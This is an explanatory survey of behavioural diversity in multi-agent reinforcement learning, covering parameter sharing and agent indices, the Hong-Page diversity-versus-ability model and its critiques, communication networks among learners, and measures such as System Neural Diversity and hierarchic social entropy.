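# Behavioural diversity in populations of learning agents and its effect on collective problem-solving

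## Learning agents, shared policies and where diversity can arise

Behavioural diversity in a group of artificial agents is the degree to which the agents would act differently in the same situation. Engineers who train agents to solve a task together have to decide how much diversity to allow. They can give all the agents the same rule for acting or let each develop its own. A shared rule takes less training and suits tasks in which every agent should do the same thing. Separate rules make it easier to divide the labour. Most research on this choice belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared, usually simulated environment, guided by a numerical reward.

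### Agents, policies and a team reward

An agent is a program or a program-controlled robot that repeatedly observes what it can sense of its environment, such as the positions of nearby objects, and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. A policy can be deterministic, always returning the same action for the same input, or stochastic, giving each action a probability and choosing at random according to those probabilities. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines a policy over the agent's whole history of observations and actions, because the latest observation alone often omits relevant information.

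In cooperative MARL, all agents act simultaneously at each time step, each on its own information. The environment then moves to a new state, each agent gets a new observation, and the team receives a single shared reward, R(s, a), which depends on the state s and the combination of actions a. The aim is to find the set of policies, one per agent, with the highest expected total reward over an episode. Later rewards often count for less, with a reward t steps ahead weighted by γ^t, where γ lies between 0 and 1.

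A training run starts from networks with random weights. The agents play many episodes, and after each batch the learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward more probable. The starting weights and the agents' exploration both involve chance, so two runs of the same method can produce different policies. Researchers therefore repeat a run several times and report the average. In most methods, the algorithm can use all the agents' observations during training, but each trained agent acts only on its own.

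### Parameter sharing

Parameter sharing means training one network on all agents' experience and using it for every agent. *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to 1993 and its use with deep networks to 2017. Sharing is appealing because it gives the network more data to learn from. If ten agents each act for a thousand steps, a shared network learns from ten thousand observations and actions, whereas each of ten separate networks learns from a thousand.

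*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) compared nine algorithms with and without parameter sharing. Average returns were higher with sharing in every environment except the matrix games, which are small tables of payoffs. The differences in these averages were not statistically significant, but the differences for several individual pairs of algorithm and task were, and the gains were largest where rewards were rare. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) used sharing wherever agents had identical observation and action spaces, because it made learning more efficient. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, still describe full sharing as the standard.

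Sharing a policy network makes agents alike, because the network gives equal outputs for equal inputs. A training update that makes one agent more likely to turn left also makes all the others more likely to turn left when they observe the same thing.

### Two agents and two goals

Suppose two identical robots observe exactly the same scene, with one goal on the left and one on the right. The team earns 1 if the robots cover both goals and 0 if they go to the same one. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) analysed this payoff as the "XOR game".

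A deterministic shared policy sends both robots to the same goal, so the team earns 0 however long it trains. If the shared policy instead picks the left goal with probability p, and the robots draw independently, they split up with probability 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.5 when p = 1/2. The best success rate is lower for larger teams. Four agents facing four goals have 256 combinations of choices, of which 24 cover every goal, so the best unlabelled shared policy succeeds about 9 per cent of the time. In the two-robot task, two separate policies, one that always goes left and one that always goes right, earn the full reward, and Fu and colleagues proved that separate policies can learn this solution.

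Agents can behave differently without separate networks if each agent's input includes an agent index, a label that identifies the agent. The robots' inputs are then (scene, 1) and (scene, 2), so one function can return "left" for the first robot and "right" for the second. Terry and colleagues proved that for any collection of individual policies, there is a single shared policy that, given an observation and label i, acts exactly as agent i's own policy would. A team that shares a policy with an index can therefore represent every behaviour that a team with separate policies can.

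Observations that differ between the agents can also break the tie. If the robots start in different places and each observes its own position, the shared rule "go to the nearest goal" may send them to different goals. Patil and colleagues instead have every agent draw a random number at each step and send it to the others. The resulting ranking determines which teammates each agent takes into account. Their method succeeded in every trial of the two-agent game, where deterministic shared policies stayed near 0.5. Independent coin flips cannot do this because the agents have to know each other's draws.

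### What an index achieves in training

Training may not find a division of labour even when the network can represent one, but in easy cases it does. Fu's group built a grid world in which two agents start at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge, so one has to wait. A shared policy without an agent index averaged −0.64. Adding the index raised the average to −0.48, the best possible score, and training a separate policy for each agent gave the same result.

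Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *HyperMARL* that the index was much less reliable in larger teams. They used a Specialisation Game, which rewards agents for choosing different actions, and a Synchronisation Game, which rewards them for choosing the same one. The agents could observe the team's earlier actions. The scores are averages over ten training runs.

| Game | Agents | Separate networks | Shared network | Shared network with index |
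|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Specialisation | 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Specialisation | 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Specialisation | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Synchronisation | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Synchronisation | 4 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Synchronisation | 8 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Synchronisation | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

No design is best in both games, and the gaps widen as teams grow. In the Specialisation Game with 16 agents, the index roughly doubles the shared network's score, but separate networks still score far higher.

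Tessera and colleagues attribute much of this to conflicting gradients, which are the directions in which updates move the weights. When two agents observe similar things but need different actions, the update that suits one agent partly undoes the update that suits the other. When they hid the observations and gave the shared network only the index, it did better in the Specialisation Game at every team size, and the agents' gradients stopped opposing each other. This suggests that the conflict comes from learning from index and observation together, although hiding observations is not a solution for real tasks, which usually require them. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had also reported interference among agents with different abilities and goals, even when an index was used.

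It is less certain how far the result generalises. The networks had a single layer and trained for 10,000 steps, so the scores may reflect slow learning more than a fixed limit on performance. In the combat game StarCraft, Fu's group found that adding an index to the shared policy raised its win rate on nine of ten maps.

### Different networks and different behaviour

Whether agents have separate networks does not determine whether they behave differently, though much of the literature compares teams on that basis. A single network that receives an agent index can produce several behaviours, and separate networks can converge on one. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) observed in *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* that when a task favours identical policies, separate networks learn the same policy as a shared one, but less efficiently.

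In their corridor experiment, two physically identical robots start at opposite ends of a passage wide enough for one, with recesses in the middle, and one must give way. A shared network without an index learned the task by using the robots' positions and velocities to determine which should yield, but it took about 300 training iterations, against 20 for separate networks. On real robots, where velocity estimates are noisy, the pair with the shared network kept switching which one gave way, and only 5 of 10 runs finished within 60 seconds. The pair with separate networks performed as well as in simulation.

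Bettini and colleagues call the shared network's behaviour "apparent" heterogeneity. If one robot were put in the other's place, moving at the other's speed, it would act as the other did, because its role depends on its situation. With separate networks or an index, an agent can keep its role when its situation changes. Only differences that stay with the agent count as behavioural diversity under the definition that opens this section. The usual score, System Neural Diversity (SND), follows that definition by comparing the actions that different agents would take on the same observation.

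Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, define heterogeneity by outcome instead: a team is heterogeneous if its members divide their effort among tasks in different ways. By that definition, the robots in the corridor can be heterogeneous even with a shared network. Amir's group also found that the measured advantage of separate networks disappeared as they let agents with identical networks sense more of one another. An advantage for separate networks may therefore come from poor observations, or from the lack of an index in the shared network, as much as from any lasting need for specialists. The corridor comparison is open to this objection, since its shared network had no index. A shared network with an index is a stronger baseline, but given the trouble with gradients, separate networks could outperform even that baseline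 because they are easier to train.

### Three places where diversity can arise

All the experiments so far concern *team diversity*, which means differences among agents that work on a task together. Team diversity helps by letting agents divide the labour, as when one robot goes left because the other goes right. The differences have to be complementary, because two robots that differ in speed but both go left still receive no reward.

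*Partner diversity* is variety among the agents with which a single agent trains. Only that agent is used after training. Suppose a robot has only ever trained with a partner that goes left. It learns to go right, and fails when it meets a new partner that also goes right. Training with partners of both kinds gives it a reason to watch where the other robot is heading. The aim is for the agent to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, so it does not matter whether the training group divides its labour.

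*Searcher diversity* is variety among agents that look for solutions to a common problem and share what they find. If a prize is behind one of two doors and two searchers each open one door, they are certain to find it only if they choose different doors. Only one searcher needs to succeed, because the others can copy what it finds. That copying may make the searchers alike.

A result about one of these is weak evidence about the others, and the effects can even be opposite. In a task where both robots must choose the same goal, differences within the team reduce reward. But a robot preparing to do the same task with strangers may still gain from training with varied partners, some that go left and some that go right, because it has to learn to follow them.

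### How much diversity is supposed to help

Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) make the boldest version of the claim in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, concluding that diversity is "a fundamental component of collective artificial learning". Their evidence concerns team diversity and comes from tests of team play, exploration and recovery from disruption. They also argue that researchers have neglected diversity mainly for computational reasons.

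Amir and colleagues, who include two of those three researchers, argue that whether diversity raises the reward depends on the task. For an important class of tasks, they argue, one can predict whether it will from how the team reward combines the agents' contributions. They point out that earlier researchers working on ways to produce diversity took for granted that it would raise the reward in their tasks.

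The Synchronisation Game is a counterexample to the strong claim if the claim is read literally, because one shared policy earned a perfect score at every team size. Defenders of the claim could reply that "fundamental" means only that a learning method must be able to produce diversity when a task requires it. That version is easier to accept, but it is close to the conditional claim.

In principle, giving agents separate policies cannot lower the best reward a team can reach, because the agents can still choose identical ones. The drawbacks arise during learning. The most direct is the loss of shared experience, since each network has to learn separately what a shared network learns once. In the StarCraft tests by Fu and colleagues, separate networks kept up with a shared network with an index on maps with few agents, but often fell behind on maps with many. On one map, the separate networks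 won 13 per cent of games, while the shared network won 91 per cent.

Coordination is also harder when agents have separate networks. Sixteen separate networks scored 0.07 in the Synchronisation Game because each had to settle on the same action as fifteen others that were still changing. Bettini and colleagues describe a related difficulty for their robots, which communicate. If all agents send and interpret messages in the same way, swapping two agents' inputs swaps their outputs, so the network has to learn only one response. Separate networks must learn a response for each arrangement of the same inputs.

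Computation and memory also grow, because each additional agent adds a network to store and update. Intermediate designs reduce both. Tessera's group proposed HyperMARL, which trains one shared network to generate the weights of each agent's policy. Across 22 scenarios with up to 30 agents, it matched the diversity of separate networks and remained competitive in reward.

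## Groups that search for solutions together: from Hong and Page to learning agents

The best-known argument that diversity helps a group search for solutions comes from a computer model whose agents do not learn. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, found that a team of randomly chosen problem solvers beat a team of the individually best ones. People soon applied the slogan "diversity trumps ability" well beyond the model, and lawyers relied on the result in a brief to the US Supreme Court about diversity in the armed forces.

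### The ring model

The problem is a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value of up to 100. A higher value means a better solution. An agent searches the ring with a heuristic, an ordered list of three different step sizes between 1 and 12.

An agent with the heuristic (2, 4, 7) checks the point two places clockwise and moves there if the value is higher. It then tries a step of four from wherever it stands, then a step of seven, then two again. It stops when none of its three steps leads to a higher value. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible heuristics, and an agent's individual score is the average value at which it stops, over all 2,000 starting points.

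Group members take turns searching. The first searches until it is stuck, the second carries on from the point the first reached, and the turns continue round the group until no member can find an improvement. The group's score is again the average over all starting points.

Hong and Page compared a group of the ten best individuals with random groups of ten. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (Reijula and Kuorikoski, 2022) reports that the best individuals together scored 92.56 and the random groups 94.53. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with groups of nine on 1,000 random rings. The groups of the best individuals averaged 92.53 and the random groups 94.82, and the random group scored higher on 97.6 per cent of the rings. The random groups' advantage is small, roughly 2 per cent,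 but very consistent.

### A ring worked by hand

A ring of eight points is enough to show the mechanism. After point 8 comes point 1 again.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 70 | 100 |

Suppose each agent has two different step sizes between 1 and 3, which gives six heuristics. An agent with (1, 2) that starts at point 2 first checks point 3, which has a lower value, so it stays. Its step of two then takes it to point 4. It rejects point 5 and moves to point 6, then rejects point 7 and moves to point 8, which has the highest value on the ring, 100. The agent reaches point 8 from seven of the eight starting points. From point 1, its steps lead only to values of 30 and 20, so it stays at 50. Its individual score is (7 × 100 + 50) / 8 = 93.75.

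| Heuristics | Individual score | Where they get stuck |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (2, 1) | 93.75 | Point 1, value 50 |
| (1, 3) and (3, 1) | 92.50 | Point 6, value 80 |
| (2, 3) and (3, 2) | 88.75 | Point 7, value 70 |

The two best individuals are (1, 2) and (2, 1). As a team they still score 93.75, because both get stuck at point 1. Replacing (2, 1) with (2, 3), one of the two worst individuals, produces a team that reaches 100 from every starting point. When (1, 2) is stuck at point 1, the new member tries a step of two, fails, and then takes a step of three to point 4, from which it continues to points 6 and 8.

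A team of (1, 3) and (3, 2), which contains neither of the best individuals, also always reaches the top. Of the 15 possible pairs, 12 have all three step sizes between them and always reach the top, and a randomly chosen pair averages 98.3.

The result has two causes. Agents with different steps rarely get stuck in the same place, and the best individuals tend to be alike because the same steps work well for all of them on a given ring. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* calls these "functional diversity" and "expert homogeneity".

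### The theorem

Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain why the simulation came out as it did. It covers any finite set of possible solutions with a single best one, and any pool of agents that meets these assumptions:

- An agent never moves to a worse solution, and running it again from where it stopped changes nothing.
- Every agent fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point.
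- From every solution except the best, at least one agent in the pool moves. (This is the diversity assumption.)
- One agent has a higher average score than all the others.

Agents work in relay, and a random draw may include the same agent more than once. The conclusion is that, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ < N such that N₁ agents drawn at random do better together than the N₁ best of N agents drawn at random.

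The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), explains Hong and Page's proof with a die whose faces stand for six agents. The random group comes from fifty rolls, which almost certainly produce at least one copy of every agent. The other group is the best fifty agents from 10,000 rolls. The best agent will have come up far more than fifty times, so this group consists of fifty copies of it. Fifty copies do no better than one, because an agent that runs again from its own stopping point stays there, and by assumption any single agent sometimes fails to find the best solution. With all six agents, the random group always finds it, because from any other solution at least one of them can move to a better one.

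### Thompson's objections and the replies

Thompson found an error in this last step. If two solutions have equal values, an agent can move from one to the other without improving. In Thompson's counterexample, four solutions have values 1, 2, 2 and 3, and three agents meet all the published assumptions but as a group do no better than the best agent alone. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, and later defenders accepted this extra condition.

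Thompson's larger complaint is that the repaired theorem is trivial. It compares a whole pool with one of its members, and its assumptions already guarantee that the pool succeeds and that the member sometimes fails. Thompson adds that the theorem has no bearing on hiring, because an employer cannot draw fifty copies from six applicants. Ten copies of one algorithm told to paint a house will all paint the same wall, which ten people are unlikely to do.

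The theorem also does not cover the simulation. Unless the highest point on the ring is within a single step of the second-highest, every agent gets stuck at the second-highest, which violates the diversity assumption. With steps of up to 20, as in the version Thompson analysed, this happens on about 99 in 100 random rings.

Grim and colleagues side with the defenders. They cite Kuehn (2017) as showing that Thompson's criticisms, apart from the one about ties, do little damage to the way political theorists use the result. They also regard the simulation as the real evidence and the theorem as a partial explanation of it. That seems right. The theorem relies on a random group large enough to include the best agent, but nine agents drawn at random from 1,320 include the best one less than 1 per cent of the time, so their success needs another explanation.

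Thompson suggested that the random teams may have done well because they were random, just as randomised algorithms often beat deterministic ones. To test this, Thompson built teams that were as diverse as possible on Hong and Page's measure. All of them did worse than the median of 200 random teams, which is hard to explain if diversity causes the success.

The problem is the measure, which counts the positions at which two lists differ. By this measure, (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) are completely different, although they contain the same steps. On the eight-point ring, (1, 2) and (2, 1) would also count as completely different, although they get stuck at the same point. Grim and colleagues instead measured coverage, which is how many of the available step sizes a group has between its members. Groups built by a fixed rule to maximise coverage clearly outperformed random ones. Singer, one of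 the team, defended the same conclusion in a separate 2019 paper, *Diversity, not randomness, trumps ability*. The defenders have the stronger argument on this point.

However, Reijula and Kuorikoski found that nearly half of the random groups in Hong and Page's set-up cover all twelve step sizes. Such a group tries almost everything within reach, so its members need little skill. Reijula and Kuorikoski also ran an earlier Hong-Page model, in which a solution is a string of zeros and ones and a heuristic flips some of the digits. When starting points were random and the order of moves varied, random and high-ability groups did about equally well.

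Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, writes out every assumption the theorem needs, including several that the original left unstated. The main conclusion then follows in a few lines, without probability or copies of agents. The random draws only ensure that the groups have the right members, and a similar argument would work for balls in a box. Romaniega also proves that a large enough random group always reaches the best solution unanimously, and treats this implausible result as a reason to doubt the assumptions.

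Much of this critique concerns copies. The theorem would not hold if a second copy of an agent could improve on the first one's answer, or if copies could split the work. Romaniega proves a rival theorem, "ability trumps diversity", from more realistic assumptions of this kind. The objection is strong for a committee of people, but for software it depends on the design. Copies of a deterministic policy add nothing in a relay, whereas copies that choose their actions partly at random, or that start from different places, can find different solutions.

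### Smoother problems favour the best

On Hong and Page's rings, neighbouring points have unrelated values, so no heuristic is good in general. The nine best agents on one ring may all use steps of 4 and 12, while none of the nine best on the next ring does. Grim and colleagues suggest calling these agents the "luckiest" rather than the "best". They reserve "expert" for agents that do well on new problems of the same kind.

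They smoothed the ring so that such experts could exist. With a smoothing factor of 5, for instance, only about every fifth point gets a random value, and straight lines fill the gaps. An agent can then climb a slope, and its score on one ring predicts its score on another of the same smoothness. On random rings, each step size appears in 20 to 30 per cent of the top nine heuristics, but at a smoothing factor of 5, nearly all of the top nine contain both a step of 1, which climbs slopes, and a step of 12, which jumps over valleys.

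Random groups outperformed groups of the best individuals only up to a smoothing factor of about 4. Above that, groups of the best individuals did slightly better. At a factor of 6, they scored 0.760 and random groups scored 0.756, out of a maximum of 1.

The crossover moves with the other settings. At a smoothing factor of 8, the best individuals win if steps go up to 12, but random groups win again if steps go up to 24. As a rough rule, random groups lead when the largest available step is at least three times the smoothing factor, because the best agents cover a smaller share of the available steps as the range grows. Random membership also works better in larger groups, while choosing the best works better in smaller ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Philosophy*, a different mix of random and top members does best if all members announce their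 results at once and move to the highest, instead of searching in relay.

Reijula and Kuorikoski came to a similar view using a different method. They added a rising staircase of values to the random ring, which groups could climb only with certain combinations of steps. High-ability groups did better than random groups when the group was small and the staircase needed few different steps. Random groups had a slight advantage when the group was large and the staircase needed many different steps.

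*Give a Hard Problem to a Diverse Team*, a study of artificial agents, proves a related result: in its model, a diverse team performs better as the number of possible actions grows. Together, these results show that the value of variety depends on the problem and the group. Variety helps when there are many possible approaches, when success on one problem is a poor predictor of success on the next, and when the group has room for members who add something new.

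### When searchers copy each other

Unlike the members of a Hong-Page group, whose heuristics are fixed, learning agents change as they learn. If they learn from each other, they can lose the variety that made the group useful.

In simulations in *Better than best* (Wu, 2024), agents who adopted a randomly chosen solution that was better than their own could outperform agents who always adopted the best one they knew of. Always adopting the best known solution draws everyone to the same one, even though it looks wiser for each individual. A group needs variety for long enough to explore, and then needs good solutions to spread. Researchers call this temporary variety transient diversity, as in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*.

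Limiting who communicates with whom can slow the copying. Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues (2022), in *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation*, tested this on reinforcement learners with a framework called SAPIENS. Ten agents each play their own copy of a crafting game, so they do not need to coordinate their actions. Each agent trains its own deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring. The network learns these estimates from the agent's replay buffer, a store of past steps. At the end of an episode, an agent may copy a random sample of its stored steps into its neighbours' buffers.

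In the game WordCraft, a player combines two elements at a time. A valid combination yields a new element and a reward, but only the first time, and rewards rise as the player moves along a chain of inventions. The researchers compared four communication networks. In the *fully connected* network, every agent shares with every other. In the *ring*, each agent shares with its two neighbours. The *small-world* network has tight clusters with a few long-range links. In the *dynamic* network, agents work in pairs and occasionally visit another pair for a while.

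| Task | Structure | Which network won |
|---|---|---|
| Single path | One chain of inventions, with no wrong turnings | None: all four succeeded in every trial |
| Merging paths | Two chains that end in modest rewards, and a better third chain that needs elements from both | Dynamic, in 65% of trials (ring 20%, fully connected 0%) |
| Best of ten paths | Ten chains, of which one pays most | Dynamic, significantly ahead of every other method |

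A trial counts as a success if at least one agent finds the best solution. On the single path, the four networks never failed. A lone DQN failed in 20 per cent of trials, and Ape-X, in which ten workers collect experience for a single learner, failed in 15 per cent. Behaving alike does not hold a group back when there is only one path to the solution, and the fastest method was A2C, in which ten workers all train one central network. It first succeeded after about 36,000 steps, compared with 648,000 for the lone DQN.

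The order reversed on the merging paths task, where A2C never succeeded and Ape-X succeeded in 5 per cent of trials. To see why, suppose one member of a fully connected group makes progress on chain A. Its rewarded steps enter the other nine buffers, and all ten agents raise their estimates for chain A. Since the agents mostly choose the actions with the highest estimates, they gather more experience of chain A, and soon nobody is exploring chain B. But the best solution requires two inventions from each chain. In the dynamic network, one pair can master chain A while another masters chain B. A visitor then carries experience of one chain to agents who know the other, and one of them can try combining inventions from both.

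Nisioti and colleagues explain their results in this way, in line with earlier studies of human groups. The effect of group size also fits this explanation, since adding agents improved the partially connected groups and made the fully connected ones worse.

The merging-paths task gives stronger evidence that full sharing hurts than that partial sharing helps. In that task, ten agents that shared nothing did not differ significantly from the dynamic group. The dynamic group clearly beat isolated agents only in the task with ten paths. Besides variety, the communication network also changes how much of other agents' experience each agent receives. In a fully connected group, an agent can receive nine batches of other agents' experience for every round of its own, while an agent in a pair receives one. Some of the harm from full sharing may come from training an agent mostly on steps it would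 not have taken itself.

In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024), Nisioti and other colleagues later had groups of language models play Little Alchemy 2, the commercial game on which WordCraft is based. Groups with changing connections again outperformed fully connected ones.

All ten SAPIENS agents run the same learning algorithm, so their differences come from chance and from the network. When agents differ from the outset, their positions in the network also matter. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, simulated differences in ability and in knowledge. Mixing agents of different abilities worked best throughout. When agents differed in knowledge, grouping similar ones together worked better in the long run because it kept the network as a whole diverse. Neighbours with the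 same knowledge overwrite little of what each other knows, and different clusters keep exploring different ideas.

### Keeping only the best answer

Group members can also work separately, without copying one another, and the group keeps the best answer. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) tests this method against a relay like Hong and Page's, in simulations and in experiments with people. Which method did better depended on how much freedom each individual had to change a solution and on how complex the problem was.

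Poppy, the method in *Winner Takes It All* (2022), trains separate solvers to specialise. Its four test problems are finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities (the travelling salesman problem), routing delivery vehicles with limited capacity, packing a knapsack, and scheduling jobs on machines.

Training starts from one policy that can already solve such problems reasonably well. Its encoder processes the description of a problem, and its decoder builds the solution step by step. Poppy makes several copies of the decoder that share the encoder. Every copy attempts the same batch of problems, and on each problem only the copy with the best result learns. The copies begin identical, but by chance one does slightly better on some problems. It then trains on those problems, improves at them, and gets the best result on more problems like them.

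To see why this reward favours specialists, suppose there are two equally common kinds of routing problem, and a generalist scores 8 on both. Specialist A scores 10 on the first kind and 4 on the second, and specialist B does the reverse. Each specialist averages only 7, so a method that judges agents one by one would prefer two generalists. But if only the better answer to each problem counts, the two specialists together score 10 on every problem, while the two generalists score 8. Differences between agents therefore develop in Poppy without a separate bonus, because they raise the population's score.

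This resembles the eight-point ring, where weaker individuals made a stronger team, but variety helps in a different way. In a Hong-Page relay, one agent continues from where another got stuck, whereas Poppy's agents never see each other's routes. They therefore cannot become alike by copying. They also cannot combine half of one good route with half of another, whereas the dynamic groups in SAPIENS could combine two chains of inventions.

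Keeping the best answer requires running every agent on every problem and having a quick way to compare the answers. In routing problems, this only takes measuring the length of each route. A single policy that chooses at random among promising routes will produce different routes on different attempts, so a population of sixteen agents should be compared with a single policy given sixteen attempts. Otherwise, part of the population's advantage may come from having more tries.

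## How behavioural diversity is measured

The dispute over Hong and Page's model was partly about how to measure differences between agents. Researchers who train agents have a similar problem, but a neural network has no short list of steps to compare. Networks with different weights can behave identically, so researchers usually compare the networks' outputs for the same observation.

### System Neural Diversity

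SND, which Bettini, Shankar and Prorok set out in *System Neural Diversity* (2025), applies to agents with continuous actions, such as a velocity. For each observation, an agent's policy returns a normal distribution for each dimension of the action, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the agent draws its action from these distributions. The calculation has five steps:

1. Let the team act for several episodes and record what every agent observes.
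2. Give one recorded observation to the policies of agents i and j.
3. Calculate the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two action distributions.
4. Repeat this for all the recorded observations and take the average, d(i, j).
5. Average d(i, j) over all pairs of agents.

The Wasserstein distance is the least effort it takes to reshape one distribution into the other by moving probability, where moving it further costs more. For normal distributions with independent action dimensions k, it has a simple formula:

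W₂ = √( Σₖ [ (μᵢₖ − μⱼₖ)² + (σᵢₖ − σⱼₖ)² ] )

Suppose there is one dimension, with means of 0 and 3 and standard deviations of 1 and 5. The distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. If the standard deviations are equal, only the gap between the means remains, which is 3. For a team of n agents, the last step is then

SND = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j), summed over all pairs with i < j.

Bettini and colleagues preferred the Wasserstein distance to the better-known Kullback-Leibler divergence because trained policies often have very little randomness left. As the spread of two policies shrinks towards zero, their Kullback-Leibler divergence grows without limit, even if their means are close, while their Wasserstein distance approaches the difference between the means.

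SND is measured in the units of the action, so a score of 1 may mean quite different things in different tasks. If velocities run from −1 to 1, two robots that always choose opposite extremes are 2 apart, whether or not the difference matters for the task.

In a simple test, Bettini and colleagues trained four simulated robots, each with its own network, to drive to assigned goals. When every robot had a different goal, the behavioural distance between any two was about 1.4. The distance was about 0.1 between robots that shared a goal. All the teams earned the same reward, so reward would not have shown which teams contained robots with different policies.

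Each pair of agents compared adds computation. A team of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs and a team of 500 has 124,750. Ray (2026) showed in *Graph-SND* that a random tenth of the pairs is enough for a good estimate. With 500 agents, this cut the time for one calculation from 15.5 seconds to 1.6. Sampling works well for estimating an average but would miss most pairs of duplicate agents.

### Adding agents to a team

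SND is an average over pairs of agents, so if every pair is the same distance apart, SND equals that distance however many agents there are. For example, adding a third agent that differs from the first two as much as they differ from each other leaves SND unchanged. SND can therefore be used to compare teams of different sizes, but it does not measure how many distinct roles a team has.

Hierarchic social entropy, an older measure, reflects the number of roles. Balch (2000), in *Hierarchic Social Entropy*, sorts robots into groups and calculates the Shannon entropy of the group sizes, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each group's share of the robots. H is 0 if all the robots are in one group and 2 if they are divided equally among four.

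The grouping depends on how much difference the researcher tolerates within a group. With no tolerance, robots that differ at all belong to separate groups, and with enough tolerance they all belong to one. Balch therefore calculates the entropy H at every level of tolerance and integrates the results. If every pair of n robots differs by x, H is log₂ n for every tolerance below x and 0 above it, so the total is x log₂ n, which grows with the size of the team.

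Bettini and colleagues calculated both measures in the goal task. In one set of runs, every robot had its own goal, and in the other, half the team went to one goal and the other half to another.

| Robots | Own goals: SND | Own goals: hierarchic entropy | Two shared goals: SND | Two shared goals: hierarchic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 4 | 1.43 | 3.17 | 0.98 | 1.65 |
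| 6 | 1.42 | 4.32 | 0.85 | 1.76 |
| 8 | 1.43 | 5.21 | 0.81 | 1.91 |

With two shared goals, SND falls as the team grows because a larger share of the pairs consists of robots with the same goal. If the two halves of a team of n robots are x apart, SND is x × n / (2(n − 1)), which drops from x for two robots towards half of x for large teams. Hierarchic entropy rises slightly because robots with the same goal behave slightly differently, and it would stay constant if they behaved identically.

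Neither measure is better for every purpose. A soccer team that adds a second goalkeeper may become more reliable while its SND falls. A team of eight specialists can have the same SND as a team of two specialists, even though it covers four times as many roles.

Balch's early work also shows that a link between measured diversity and success is hard to interpret. In simulated soccer with four robots a side, teammates that shared one reward learned different roles. Their teams had an entropy of 1.5 and beat a fixed opponent by 6 goals to 4 on average. Robots that were rewarded individually all learned to play as forwards, and their teams had an entropy of 0 and lost by 6 goals to 4. The shared reward may have improved play in other ways too, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity.

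### Different teams with the same average

In a simple example, three agents have one action dimension and equal spread, so the distance between two agents is the gap between their means. Each agent's mean is the same for every observation.

| Means | Distances between pairs | SND | Smallest distance | Hierarchic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 3 | 0, 3, 3 | 2 | 0 | 2.75 |
| 0, 1.5, 3 | 1.5, 1.5, 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.88 |

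SND is 2 for both teams, even though two agents in the first team behave identically and all three in the second behave differently. When three agents lie on a line, the middle one can be anywhere between the other two without changing the average distance, because moving it towards one takes it equally far from the other. The smallest distance does distinguish the teams, since it is zero only in the first. Hierarchic entropy also distinguishes them, because the first team never has more than two groups.

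Training agents to maximise the average distance between them may even reward duplication. Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a small task that has five equally good policies, represented by the four corners and the centre of a square with sides of length 2. The average distance between the five points is 1.93. Replacing the centre with a second copy of one corner raises the average to 2.05, even though the population now has only four distinct solutions.

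Parker-Holder and colleagues instead convert the distances into similarities between 0 and 1, arrange them in a matrix and take its determinant. The determinant is 0 whenever two policies are identical and approaches 1 as they all become very dissimilar. With one reasonable setting of their similarity formula, the team with means of 0, 1.5 and 3 gets about 0.35, and the team with the duplicate gets 0.

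The determinant and the smallest distance have the opposite weakness to the average. Both are 0 whether a team of eight has a single pair of duplicates or eight identical agents. The smallest distance is therefore most useful alongside an average.

### Discrete actions

Many games offer a few separate actions, such as up, down, left and right, with no natural distance between them. For these, researchers often use the Jensen-Shannon divergence of the population. In a state s, it is

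JSD(s) = H( average of the policies in s ) − average of H( each policy in s ),

where H is again Shannon entropy, now applied to the probabilities of the actions. The population's score is the average over many states.

Suppose one agent always goes left and another always goes right. Their average policy goes left half the time, so it has an entropy of 1 bit. Each agent's own policy has an entropy of 0, so the divergence is 1 bit. If both agents instead choose by tossing a coin, their average policy and their individual policies all have an entropy of 1 bit. Subtracting the individual entropy from the average policy's entropy removes this shared randomness and leaves a divergence of 0.

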